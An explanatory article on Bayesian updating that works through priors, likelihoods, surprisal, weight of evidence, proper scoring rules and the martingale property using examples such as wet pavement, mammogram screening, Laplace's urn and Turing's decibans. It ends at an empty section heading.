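# Bayesian updating: how an observation counts against the hypotheses that predicted it poorly

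## How does an observation change belief in competing hypotheses?

Bayesian updating is a method for revising degrees of belief using new evidence. You start with some confidence in each of several competing hypotheses. When you observe something, you ask how probable each hypothesis made that observation, then shift your confidence toward the hypotheses that made it more probable.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. A hypothesis is a proposition that may or may not be true and that affects what you can expect to observe. The hypotheses you compare must exclude one another and together cover every possibility, so that your credences in them add up to 1.

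Your credence in a hypothesis before you take an observation into account is its prior, and your credence afterward is its posterior. The likelihood connects the two. It is the probability that the hypothesis assigns to what you observed, written P(E|H) and read as "the probability of E given H." The term is awkward because in everyday English the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the terminology unfortunate but now unavoidable, and its running example shows how much a likelihood can differ from a posterior. About 2.4 million Americans died in 2000, of whom roughly 1.36 million were 75 or older. Given that a randomly chosen American died that year, the probability that the person was at least 75 is therefore 57%. But about 16.6 million Americans were that old, so given that someone was at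 least 75, the probability that they died that year was only 8.2%. Bayes' rule is used to calculate one of these probabilities from the other.

### The rule in three steps

Suppose you step outside in the morning and the pavement is wet. It may have rained overnight, it may have stayed dry but a street cleaner came past, or neither may have happened. You had given these hypotheses priors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, based on the forecast and what you know of the street.

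We next assign a likelihood to the wet pavement under each hypothesis. Overnight rain usually leaves the pavement wet in the morning, so we use 0.9. A street cleaner does so a little less reliably, so we use 0.8. If neither came, a burst pipe or heavy dew could still wet the pavement, but that is rare, so we use 0.05.

1. Multiply each prior by its likelihood.
2. Add up the products.
3. Divide each product by the sum.

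| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of wet pavement | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Street cleaner | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.38 | 1 |

The sum, 0.38, is the overall probability of the observation, written P(E). It is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors, and it is also the chance you should have given to wet pavement before you opened the door. Dividing by it is the rescaling step. The three products add up to only 0.38, credences have to add up to 1, and so every product must grow by the same factor. Because the factor is the same for all of them, rescaling leaves their proportions alone. In symbols, the whole procedure is

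P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

A hypothesis therefore gains credence exactly when its likelihood is higher than P(E). The probability of the street cleaner hypothesis more than doubled, from 0.1 to 0.21, although the rain hypothesis predicted the wet pavement slightly better and remains far more probable.

"Neither" began as the most probable hypothesis, with twice the credence of rain, and fell from 0.6 to 0.08. The observation didn't refute it, since a pipe could have burst. Its credence fell only because the observation had a probability of 0.05 under "neither", compared with 0.9 and 0.8 under the other two hypotheses. Surprisal measures, in bits, how badly a hypothesis predicted an observation. Outright refutation is the special case in which the likelihood is zero. The product of prior and likelihood is then zero, and no later observation can bring the hypothesis back, because zero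 times anything is zero. For the same reason, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever you observe.

At the other extreme, a hypothesis may logically entail the observation, which gives it a likelihood of 1. General relativity entails that a massive body such as the Sun can deflect light, and two expeditions organized by the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed this effect during the solar eclipse of May 1919. When the likelihood is 1, the posterior is the prior divided by P(E), so it rises most when the observation was improbable overall. In an invented example, a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory. If she thought the effect had only a 5% chance of appearing were the theory false, P(E) is 0.24 and her credence rises to 0.83. If she thought it had a 50% chance of appearing anyway, P(E) is 0.6 and her credence rises only to 0.33.

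Bayes' rule does not determine what your priors should be. A neighbor who saw a cloudless sky at midnight might have given rain only 0.05, the street cleaner 0.1 and "neither" 0.85. Using the same likelihoods, she ends up at 0.27, 0.48 and 0.25, so she considers the street cleaner the most likely explanation. You and she agree on how well each hypothesis predicted the wet pavement, and you disagree only because your priors differed. Being able to separate likelihoods from priors is a large part of the rule's practical appeal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can often settle a likelihood from known frequencies or the design of an experiment, even when they cannot agree on how probable the hypothesis was to begin with. Bayesians themselves disagree about priors. Some permit any set of credences that obeys the laws of probability, and others also require you to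 spread your credence evenly over certain possibilities unless you have a reason not to.

### Odds, and a test that predicts well

When only two hypotheses matter, there is a quicker way to do the sum. The odds between two hypotheses are the ratio of your credences in them. The likelihood ratio, which many authors call the Bayes factor, is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. Then

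posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

P(E) cancels because it divides both posteriors. On the wet morning, the prior odds of rain against "neither" were 0.3 to 0.6, or 1 to 2. The likelihood ratio was 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the posterior odds were 18 to 2, or 9 to 1, which agrees with the table. The likelihood ratio between rain and the street cleaner was only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the wet pavement barely helped you choose between them. Their odds were 3 to 1 before the observation and about 3.4 to 1 after it.

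The odds form also shows how a hypothesis can predict an observation very well and still be improbable afterward. Gerd Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes a breast cancer screening problem in which 1% of the women screened have cancer. A woman who has cancer tests positive with probability 90%, and a woman who does not have it tests positive with probability 9%. If a woman tests positive, how probable is it that she has cancer?

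The likelihood ratio is 90/9, or 10, so the positive result is ten times as probable if she has cancer as if she does not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. When Gigerenzer put this question to 160 gynecologists at the start of a training session, 60% of them thought the answer was between 80% and 90%. That is roughly the likelihood, which is how often women with cancer test positive, rather than the probability they were asked for.

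Counting people makes the result less strange. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, work through the same test for 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So only nine of about 98 positive results come from women with cancer. The test is wrong for only about 9% of healthy women, but there are so many of them that the false positives far outnumber the true ones.

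A positive result is still strong evidence. It raised the probability of cancer about ninefold, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore it. Had the woman tested negative, her probability would have dropped to about 1 in 900. (Weight these two possible posteriors by the chance of each result and they average out to the original 1%, which is no accident.)

### More than one observation

After an update, the posteriors are your current credences, and they become the priors for your next observation. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, illustrates this with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn holds either one ball of each color or two white balls, and Laplace treats these hypotheses as equally probable at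 the outset.

Two white draws have probability 1/4 if the urn is mixed and 1 if both balls are white, so priors of 1/2 each become posteriors of 1/5 and 4/5. Updating after each draw gives the same result. The first white ball changes the probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3, and the second, with those as the new priors, changes them to 1/5 and 4/5. These posteriors also give a forecast for the third draw. White has probability 1/2 from a mixed urn and 1 from an all-white one, and weighting these by 1/5 and 4/5 gives Laplace's answer of 9/10.

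The urn is an easy case because, once you know which balls are in it, earlier draws carry no information about later ones. With most pairs of observations, the first still carries information about the second even when you assume a particular hypothesis is true. In the wet pavement example, if you now notice that the roof of a parked car is dry, the probability of that observation under each hypothesis depends on whether you have already taken the pavement into account.

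If it rained and the pavement is still wet, the car should be wet too, so a dry roof has a probability of perhaps 0.04. If you look at the car first, the rain may have fallen early in the night and dried everywhere, so the probability of a dry roof given rain is 0.12. Once you have seen the dry roof, the probability of wet pavement given rain drops from 0.9 to about 0.3, because any rain was probably early. Dew complicates "neither" in a similar way, because it wets car roofs on many rainless nights, and a dew heavy enough to wet the pavement would certainly wet the car. Here is one consistent set of numbers.

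| Hypothesis | Pavement first, then roof | Roof first, then pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 | 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036 |
| Street cleaner | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03 |

The columns agree because each product is the probability of wet pavement and a dry roof together under that hypothesis, and that probability does not depend on which you noticed first. Multiplying the products by the original priors and rescaling gives about 0.12 for rain, 0.68 for the street cleaner and 0.20 for "neither" in either order.

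The agreement holds only if the second likelihood takes the first observation into account. If you see the dry roof first and then use the old wet-pavement figures of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05, which ignore the roof, the probability of rain comes out at 0.28, more than twice what it should be.

People can make the same mistake when they repeat a medical test. If a second mammogram were as informative as the first, another positive result would multiply the odds of cancer by 10 again, from 10 to 99 up to 100 to 99, or about a 50% chance. But if the first result was a false alarm caused by a harmless feature of the woman's tissue, that feature will probably show up on the second scan too. The likelihood ratio for the repeat is then well below 10. If a repeat always gave the same result as the first scan, the ratio would be 1 and her probability of cancer would stay at 9%.

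### A theorem and a norm

Bayes' theorem differs from Bayesian updating, although people often use the names interchangeably. The theorem follows mathematically from the definition of conditional probability. P(H|E) is defined as the probability that H and E are both true, divided by P(E), provided P(E) is not zero. By the same definition, the probability that both are true equals P(H) × P(E|H). Substituting this into the first expression gives the theorem, P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E), which relates credences that you hold at the same time.

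Before you open the door, for example, your credence in rain is 0.3 and your credence in rain given wet pavement is 0.71. The theorem links these two credences, but it doesn't require your credence in rain to become 0.71 when you open the door and see wet pavement. Suppose it rises to 0.9 instead, with 0.05 left for each of the other hypotheses. Your credences obey the laws of probability both before and after the change, so any mistake must lie in the change itself. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that getting from the theorem to a rule for learning requires a further assumption about how credences at different times should be related.

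That assumption is conditionalization, the norm that on learning E, and nothing more, your new credence in H should be your old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a procedure on possibilities. Split each hypothesis in two according to whether the pavement is wet, and you have six possibilities, with credences as follows:

| | Pavement wet | Pavement dry |
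|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Street cleaner | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 0.57 |

When you learn that the pavement is wet, you set the right-hand column to zero and scale up the left-hand column until it adds up to 1. This gives the same posteriors as the three steps, and it shows that "neither" lost credence because almost all of its credence was on the pavement being dry.

Described this way, the norm is somewhat intuitive. The pavement is wet in all three remaining possibilities, so learning that it is wet gives you no reason to favor one over another. If you thought rain with wet pavement was nine times as probable as "neither" with wet pavement before you looked, you should still think so afterward. The leap to 0.9 changes that ratio, making rain eighteen times as probable as "neither." An intuition about ratios may not be enough to bind you, and philosophers have offered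 more formal arguments, some about bets that would be sure to lose you money and others about the accuracy of your beliefs.

This update also assumes that you learned only that the pavement was wet. If you noticed the wet pavement because you heard the street cleaner's truck go by, you also learned about the truck, and you have to conditionalize on everything you learned. Using only the pavement would leave your probability of rain at 0.71 and ignore the best evidence.

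### Bayes and Laplace

Bayes did not publish the rule himself. His friend Richard Price found an essay among his papers after his death. According to *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2020), Price sent it off on November 10, 1763, read it to the Royal Society on December 23, and had it printed in 1764. In that essay, *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes addressed a narrower problem than the general rule, which was to find the chance that an event's probability lies between two chosen limits, given how often the event has happened and failed to happen. Laplace took up the general question of reasoning from events back to their causes in a memoir of 1774, which *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes as the first widely read treatment of the subject. According to the historian Isaac Todhunter, it was also Laplace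 who stated the principle in the form it has kept. It appears in Laplace's *Essay* as the sixth of ten principles, including the instruction to multiply by the prior when the causes are not equally probable to begin with.

Bayes's essay has the same gap between theorem and norm. His third proposition is the product rule, which made the two columns agree for the pavement and the car roof. Under this rule, the probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second on the supposition that the first happens. His fifth proposition concerns a person who has actually discovered that the second event happened and asks whether the first did. In *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning*, Shafer (1982) found that the argument for the third proposition can be made rigorous, provided you represent step by step how the events are settled.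 He concluded that the argument for the fifth does not stand up to scrutiny.

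## How is a hypothesis's surprise measured, and why does only relative surprise count?

Surprisal, the measure of how badly a hypothesis predicted an observation, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood:

surprisal of E under H = −log₂ P(E|H).

An observation's surprisal in bits is the number of times you must halve 1 to reach its probability. Halving three times gives 1/8, so an observation with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A certain observation has a surprisal of 0, and one with a probability of zero has an infinite surprisal. The wet pavement in the earlier example had a surprisal of 0.15 bits under rain, 0.32 bits under the street cleaner and 4.3 bits under "neither."

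*Examples of Surprisal*, a page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, assigns one bit of surprisal to correctly calling heads on a coin toss, 3 bits to getting three heads from three coins, and about 24 bits to winning the lottery.

Surprisal uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply and logarithms add. Rain had a likelihood of 0.9 for the wet pavement and then 0.04 for the dry car roof, which multiply to 0.036. The matching surprisals, 0.15 and 4.64 bits, add up to about 4.8 bits, the surprisal of the two observations together.

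Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* works in the opposite direction and derives the logarithm from the requirement that scores add. Suppose a light can flash red, green or blue. You give green a 60% chance of coming first, and you give blue a 25% chance of following green. The light flashes green, then blue. Someone could score you on the two predictions separately, or on your single prediction of 15% for the whole sequence. If the total must be the same however you divide up the experiment, the score has to be a logarithm, and you can choose only its unit. In bits, the separate surprisals are 0.74 and 2, and the surprisal of the sequence is their sum, 2.74.

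### Blue oysters

Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise*, from an online collection of mathematical explanations, describes a bay where 1/8 of the oysters with pearls and 1/4 of the empty ones are blue. A blue oyster's color has a surprisal of 3 bits if the oyster holds a pearl and 2 bits if it is empty, so observing blue counts against the pearl hypothesis by 1 bit.

That bit is a change in log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 bits, odds of 8 to 1 are 3 bits, and odds of 1 to 8 are −3 bits. In these units, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes an addition:

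log posterior odds = log prior odds + surprisal under the alternative − surprisal under the hypothesis.

If one oyster in five in this bay has a pearl, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or −2 bits. The blue shell lowers them to −3 bits, or 1 to 8, and the probability of a pearl falls from 20% to 11%.

Now suppose blue shells are much rarer, at 4% of oysters with pearls and 8% of empty ones. The surprisals rise to 4.64 and 3.64 bits, but the difference is still 1 bit and the probability of a pearl still falls to 11%. Dividing both likelihoods by the same number adds the same number of bits to both surprisals, and the rescaling step in Bayes' rule cancels that shared factor. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the ratio of the color's frequencies in the two kinds of oyster, so a very rare color can be weak evidence about pearls, and a fairly common one can be strong evidence if it is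 common only among empty oysters.

### Weight of evidence

The difference between the two surprisals is called the weight of evidence, and it equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The mathematician Alan Turing used it to break German ciphers during the Second World War, and his statistical assistant I. J. Good spent much of his later career promoting it. Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015, typeset edition) explains the method with the example of a man who has died. One man in five dies of heart failure, and Turing wants to know whether this one did. He has three pieces of evidence, with made-up statistics that he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate."

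| Evidence | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 1.26 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 3.32 |
| Together | | | 64 | 6 |

The prior odds are 1 to 4, or −2 bits. Adding 6 bits gives 4 bits, so the odds are now 16 to 1 that he died of heart failure. Turing points out that adding the weights assumes the three facts are independent once you know the cause of death. Three multiplications would have been easy here, but in codebreaking he sometimes had to multiply thousands of factors, and clerks can add a column of small numbers quickly.

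Turing calculated in decibans, not bits. A ban is a factor of 10 in the odds, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a bit is about 3 decibans. The name comes from the town of Banbury, where a printer produced tens of thousands of sheets on which the codebreakers entered their weights of evidence (Good, 1979, *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*). Good adds that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the phrase "weight of evidence" in 1878, although Turing did not know this. Good thought that one deciban, which changes the odds by a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can detect. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good recalls that when he told Turing his method was essentially an application of Bayes's theorem, Turing answered, "I suppose so."

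Good's survey also argues for measuring evidence this way instead of by the change in probability. You can add any finite number of bits to any log-odds and still have a valid probability, but adding 0.25 to a credence of 0.9 gives an impossible 1.15. Equal changes in probability can also require very different amounts of evidence. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, which takes about 1.6 bits, while going from 0.75 to 1 takes infinitely many bits because it means ruling out every alternative.

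### Comparing a hypothesis with your own forecast

With more than two hypotheses, you can compare each one with your own overall forecast. Start from Bayes' rule and divide both sides by the prior:

P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E).

Taking logarithms turns the right-hand side into log₂ P(E|H) − log₂ P(E). Each of these terms is a surprisal with its sign reversed, so

log₂ (posterior / prior) = surprisal under your overall probability − surprisal under the hypothesis.

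A hypothesis therefore loses credence exactly when the observation's surprisal is higher under that hypothesis than under your overall probability. On the wet morning, your overall probability of wet pavement was 0.38, which is a surprisal of 1.40 bits.

| Hypothesis | Surprisal of wet pavement | Change in log₂ credence | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.15 | +1.24 | 0.3 to 0.71 |
| Street cleaner | 0.32 | +1.07 | 0.1 to 0.21 |
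| Neither | 4.32 | −2.93 | 0.6 to 0.08 |

The identity also implies that no hypothesis can gain more bits than your own surprisal, which here was 1.40, though there is no limit on how many it can lose. This is because a surprisal cannot be negative but can be arbitrarily large.

(The bits in this table are changes in the logarithm of a credence, while weight of evidence is a change in log-odds. With one oyster in five holding a pearl, the blue shell lowers the log of your credence in a pearl by 0.85 bits and raises the log of your credence in an empty shell by 0.15 bits. Together they make up the 1 bit.)

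### Two rain forecasters

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain every day and another gives 70%. It rains on seven of the next ten days. We can treat each forecast as the hypothesis that every day has the stated chance of rain, whatever happened the day before.

| | 90% forecaster | 70% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of one rainy day | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Surprisal of one dry day | 3.32 | 1.74 |
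| Seven rainy days | 1.06 | 3.60 |
| Three dry days | 9.97 | 5.21 |
| Total | 11.0 | 8.8 |

The totals differ by 2.2 bits, which is a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. If you trusted the forecasters equally at the start, the odds are now 4.6 to 1 in favor of the one who says 70%.

The 90% forecaster gave the better prediction on seven of the ten days but still lost overall, because that forecaster gained only 0.36 bits on the rival each rainy day and lost 1.58 bits each dry day. If the seven rainy days had come first, the 90% forecaster would have led by 5.8 to 1 before the three dry days cut the odds by a factor of 27.

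Meteorologists and statisticians also use surprisal to grade forecasts. A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is the surprisal with the opposite sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, cite a 1952 paper by Good for the score and note that meteorologists call it the ignorance score. They classify it as strictly proper, meaning that your expected score is best only when you report the probability you actually believe.

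To see why, suppose you believe there is a 70% chance of rain and you report q. The surprisal you should expect is

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the best report is the honest one, q = 0.7. Reporting 70% gives an expected surprisal of 0.88 bits, against 1 bit for reporting 50% and 1.10 bits for reporting 90%. Many plausible scores don't reward honesty in this way. If someone paid you a dollar times the probability you gave to what happened, an honest 70% would earn you 58 cents on average, and you could raise that to 70 cents by claiming to be certain of rain. Scores based on squared error do reward honesty, but they lack the agreement between separate and joint predictions that Yudkowsky asked for.

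Good attributes a version of this result to Turing, who remarked in 1941 that the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. The expected weight can still be small. In Good's example, you suspect a fair die of being loaded to show a six one third of the time. Each six is 1 bit of evidence for loading, and each other face is 0.32 bits against it. Since the die is fair, the evidence for fairness averages only 0.1 bits per throw.

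Overconfidence is penalized heavily because surprisal climbs steeply as a probability approaches zero. Over the same ten days, a forecaster who knew nothing and said 50% every day would have a total of exactly 10 bits, and the observations would favor that forecaster over the 90% forecaster by about 2 to 1. One who said 99% every day would have 20 bits. One who said 100% would have an infinite total from the first dry day onward, however often it rained afterward. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that the score is infinite whenever a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 turns out wrong.

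Saying 50% to everything is not a good strategy either. Yudkowsky compares two people who answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives 50% every time and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. The other gives 90% to each favored answer but gets only eight right, which is overconfident. This person still does better, with a total surprise of 7.9 bits against 10, because knowing something about the questions reduced the total by more than overconfidence raised it. Saying 80% each time would have lowered it to 7.2 bits.

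### The cost of vagueness

A forecast can also lose by spreading its probability over too many outcomes. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, you record the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts every Wednesday, from 00 to 99. A precise theory puts 90% on 51, while a vague theory puts 90% on the fifties, which is 9% for each of the ten numbers if divided evenly. A third theory gives every number 1%, and a fourth, mistaken theory puts 90% on the numbers from 00 to 09. Each theory spreads any remaining probability evenly over the other numbers.

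| Theory | Surprisal of 51 | Surprisal of 52, 51, 58 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.15 | 20.1 |
| Vague | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| Every number equal | 6.6 | 19.9 |
| Mistaken | 9.8 | 29.4 |

If the first price ends in 51, the odds of the precise theory against the vague one rise by a factor of 10. The precise theory gave 51 a probability of 90%, while the vague theory spread its 90% over the ten numbers in the fifties, which left 9% for 51. The vague theory can't assign 90% to each of those numbers, because its probabilities would then add up to more than 9 instead of 1.

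A hypothesis that is compatible with everything has the same problem in a worse form, because it has to divide its probability among all the facts that could turn up. It will lose to any hypothesis that concentrated its probability on the facts that did, even though its supporters may feel that every new fact confirms it. But a precise hypothesis does badly when its predictions are wrong. If the prices are 52, 51 and 58, the precise theory is wrong twice and falls behind the vague theory by about 800 to 1. It even falls behind the theory that gives every number 1%.

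One success also shouldn't earn the precise theory too much credit, because you could have framed 100 theories of its kind, one for each number, and only 10 of the vague kind. If you thought a fixed price and a price that varies within one set of ten were equally probable, each precise theory starts with a tenth of the credence of each vague one. A single 51 then makes the precise theory only as probable as the vague one, and a second 51 makes it ten times as probable.

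### A bridge hand

A bridge player holds 13 of the 52 cards, and there are about 635 billion possible hands. After a fair shuffle, each hand has a surprisal of 39.2 bits, much more than winning the lottery. Players see events this improbable every few minutes without changing their minds about anything, because the hand is equally improbable whether the pack is old or new and whether their partner plays well or badly. Its surprisal is 39.2 bits under all of these hypotheses, so their relative odds don't change.

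After seeing the hand, you can always invent a hypothesis that predicted it perfectly, namely that someone stacked the pack to give you exactly these cards. That hypothesis has a surprisal of 0, so it gains 39.2 bits on the fair shuffle. But before you looked, you had no more reason to expect this stacked hand than any other, so your credence in a stacked pack was divided equally among 635 billion versions. Each version started 39.2 bits below the stacked pack as a whole, so the gain only makes up that difference, and your overall credence in a stacked pack doesn't change. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about a coin that you think has a 1% chance of being rigged to produce some fixed sequence. Whatever the first ten flips are, that chance stays at 1%. If the next ten repeat them exactly, the odds become about 10 to 1 that the coin is rigged, because this time you had a particular sequence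 in mind before the flips.

A fair shuffle is as likely to deal thirteen spades as any other particular hand, but a practical joker is much more likely to choose it. Science News' *Thirteen Spades* calculates that 10 million Americans, each dealt 20 hands a day, would wait more than eight and a half years to see one such hand, and reports that mathematicians scoff at how often newspapers print stories of them. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that somebody stacked the pack, and one chance in ten that a joker would choose to give you all the spades. Being dealt thirteen spades then favors the stacked pack over a fair shuffle by 35.9 bits, which outweighs the prior of −19.9 bits and makes the odds of a joke about 60,000 to 1.

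So a low probability under a hypothesis is not by itself evidence against it. Good found the same point in a 1942 paper by the statistician Joseph Berkson and illustrates it with an urn of 100 balls, some black and some white. You want to know whether exactly 50 are black. You draw one ball at a time, putting it back after each draw, and get black 45,300 times in 90,000 draws. If 50 of the balls were black, a result at least this far from half would occur less than 5% of the time, and many researchers would reject the hypothesis for that reason.

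But the number of black balls must be a whole number. With 51 in the urn you would expect 45,900 black draws, so your result is twice as far from that prediction as it is from 45,000. The surprisal under 51 black balls is higher by nearly 9 bits, a factor of about 400, and it is higher still under every other number. The "significant" result is strong evidence for the hypothesis that a significance test would reject. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, go so far as to argue that learning requires at least two rival hypotheses, since a hypothesis can only predict well or badly relative to another. (If every hypothesis on your list predicted badly, the least bad one still gains.)

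### Other meanings of surprise

Arbital calls −log P(E|H) "Bayesian surprise," but most researchers use that name for something else. Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* defines it as the distance between your prior and posterior credences. For each hypothesis, you take the logarithm of posterior over prior, then average these logarithms, weighted by the posteriors. On the wet morning this comes to 0.88 bits, while your surprisal is 1.40 bits. For an ordinary bridge hand, the surprisal is 39.2 bits and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

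Television static shows the same contrast. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls it the snow-screen paradox. Every frame of static is one of a vast number of equally probable patterns, so its surprisal is always enormous, but your beliefs change only at the start, when you conclude that the set has lost its signal. To test whether people look at what has high Bayesian surprise, Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching television clips and video games, and used a computer model to calculate the surprise at each point on the screen. About 72% of the viewers' gaze shifts went to places with more than the average amount, and this measure predicted their gaze better than five others, including motion and contrast. However, the model captured only simple visual features, not what the viewers believed about the program.

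In *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) compare 18 mathematical definitions and find no consensus on which one should count as surprise. In their example, you open the curtains and see fresh snow after a forecast of sunshine. You may feel surprised because you expected something else, or because you now have to trust the forecast less. One of their measures, meant for a world that can change abruptly, is the surprisal under your current beliefs minus the surprisal under the beliefs you held before you had learned anything. Here too the difference between surprisals guides the update, and a large difference suggests that you should start learning afresh.

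None of these quantities quite matches the feeling of surprise. In 2009 the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers in two consecutive draws. Officials insisted that manipulation was impossible, but the authorities set up a commission to investigate. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) point out in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that the repeat was no less probable than any other draw. They propose that people feel surprise when they notice a pattern where their view of the world implies only noise, because a pattern suggests some other cause. This fits the thirteen spades well, since a prankster might choose a hand that can be described in two words.

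You can also feel surprised without changing your beliefs. Maguire and colleagues give the example of a cloud shaped like a dog, which catches your attention but, once you have thought about it, leaves your beliefs about clouds unchanged. Surprise can even come before there are any likelihoods to compare. If a brick flies through your window, you are startled because you had never considered the possibility, and you have to think of hypotheses about who threw it before you can ask which of them made the event more probable.

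## Why must the average of your possible future credences equal your present one?

In Gigerenzer's screening problem, a woman waiting for her mammogram result has a 9.8% chance of a positive result, which would raise her probability of cancer to 9.2%, and a 90.2% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.11%. Multiplying each probability of cancer by the chance of that result gives 0.9% and 0.1%, which add up to the 1% she started with.

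The average of your possible later credences, each weighted by your present probability for the observation that would lead to it, equals your present credence. This is called the martingale property, and it holds for any hypothesis and any set of possible observations, provided you will update by Bayes' rule.

A martingale is a sequence of quantities in which the next value, averaged over everything that could happen next, always equals the current one. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. If she has $10 and bets $1 on a fair coin, she will have either $9 or $11 after the toss, which average to $10. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) quote the mathematician Joseph Doob's 1971 remark that the "game man plays with nature as he learns more and more is fair."

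In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt show that your forecasts can't all be well calibrated if your present credence differs from the average of your possible future ones. Suppose you give rain on Friday an 80% chance every Monday and a 20% chance every Tuesday. The fraction of Fridays with rain can't be both 80% and 20%, so at least one day's forecasts are badly calibrated. Now suppose you say 50% every Monday, and a television forecast that evening moves you to 60% in half of all weeks and to 40% in the other half. Both days' forecasts can then be well calibrated, because 60% and 40% average to 50%, but they couldn't both be if you had said 55% on Mondays.

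### The proof

List the possible observations as E₁, E₂ and so on, so that you will make exactly one of them.

1. Multiply each possible posterior by the overall probability of the observation that would produce it, and add up the results: P(H|E₁) × P(E₁) + P(H|E₂) × P(E₂) + …
2. Use Bayes' rule to replace each posterior. The first term becomes [P(H) × P(E₁|H) / P(E₁)] × P(E₁), and the others change in the same way.
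3. Cancel P(E₁) in the first term, P(E₂) in the second, and so on. This leaves P(H) × P(E₁|H) + P(H) × P(E₂|H) + …
4. Take out the common factor: P(H) × [P(E₁|H) + P(E₂|H) + …].
5. The likelihoods in the brackets sum to 1, because if H is true you will still make exactly one of the observations. The result is P(H).

The cancellation in step 3 explains why the average equals your present credence. Bayes' rule divides by P(E), so an observation you thought improbable can move your credence a long way. But you expect to make that observation only with probability P(E), and the two effects offset exactly.

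In the wet pavement example, your credence of 0.3 in rain consisted of 0.27 for rain with wet pavement and 0.03 for rain with dry pavement. When you open the door, you divide 0.27 by 0.38, the chance of wet pavement, if the pavement is wet, or 0.03 by 0.62, the chance of dry pavement, if it is dry. Your new credence in rain is therefore about 0.71 or 0.05. Averaging these posteriors multiplies each by the same chance you divided by, which gives back 0.27 and 0.03, and these add up to 0.3.

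Because each posterior serves as the next prior, the balance also holds over any number of observations. The proof shows that Bayes' rule has this property, but doesn't rule out that other rules have it too. It also assumes that you will follow Bayes' rule. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, states the property for someone who is certain of remaining rational, and philosophers disagree about what to say about people who expect to forget things or reason badly.

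The weights in the average have to be your own. Your neighbor, who saw a cloudless sky at midnight, gave rain a prior of 0.05 and so expects wet pavement with a probability of 0.17. If she averages your two possible posteriors for rain using her weights, she gets 0.16, which is below your prior of 0.3. If you average hers using your weights, you get 0.11, which is above her prior of 0.05. Each of you expects that seeing the pavement will, on average, bring the other's credence closer to your own but leave your own unchanged. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, presents a general theorem of this kind by the economists Kartik, Lee and Suen, for two people who agree on the likelihoods but not on the priors. It requires the possible observations to have a natural order, so that higher ones always favor higher values of the unknown quantity.

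### A letter in a desk

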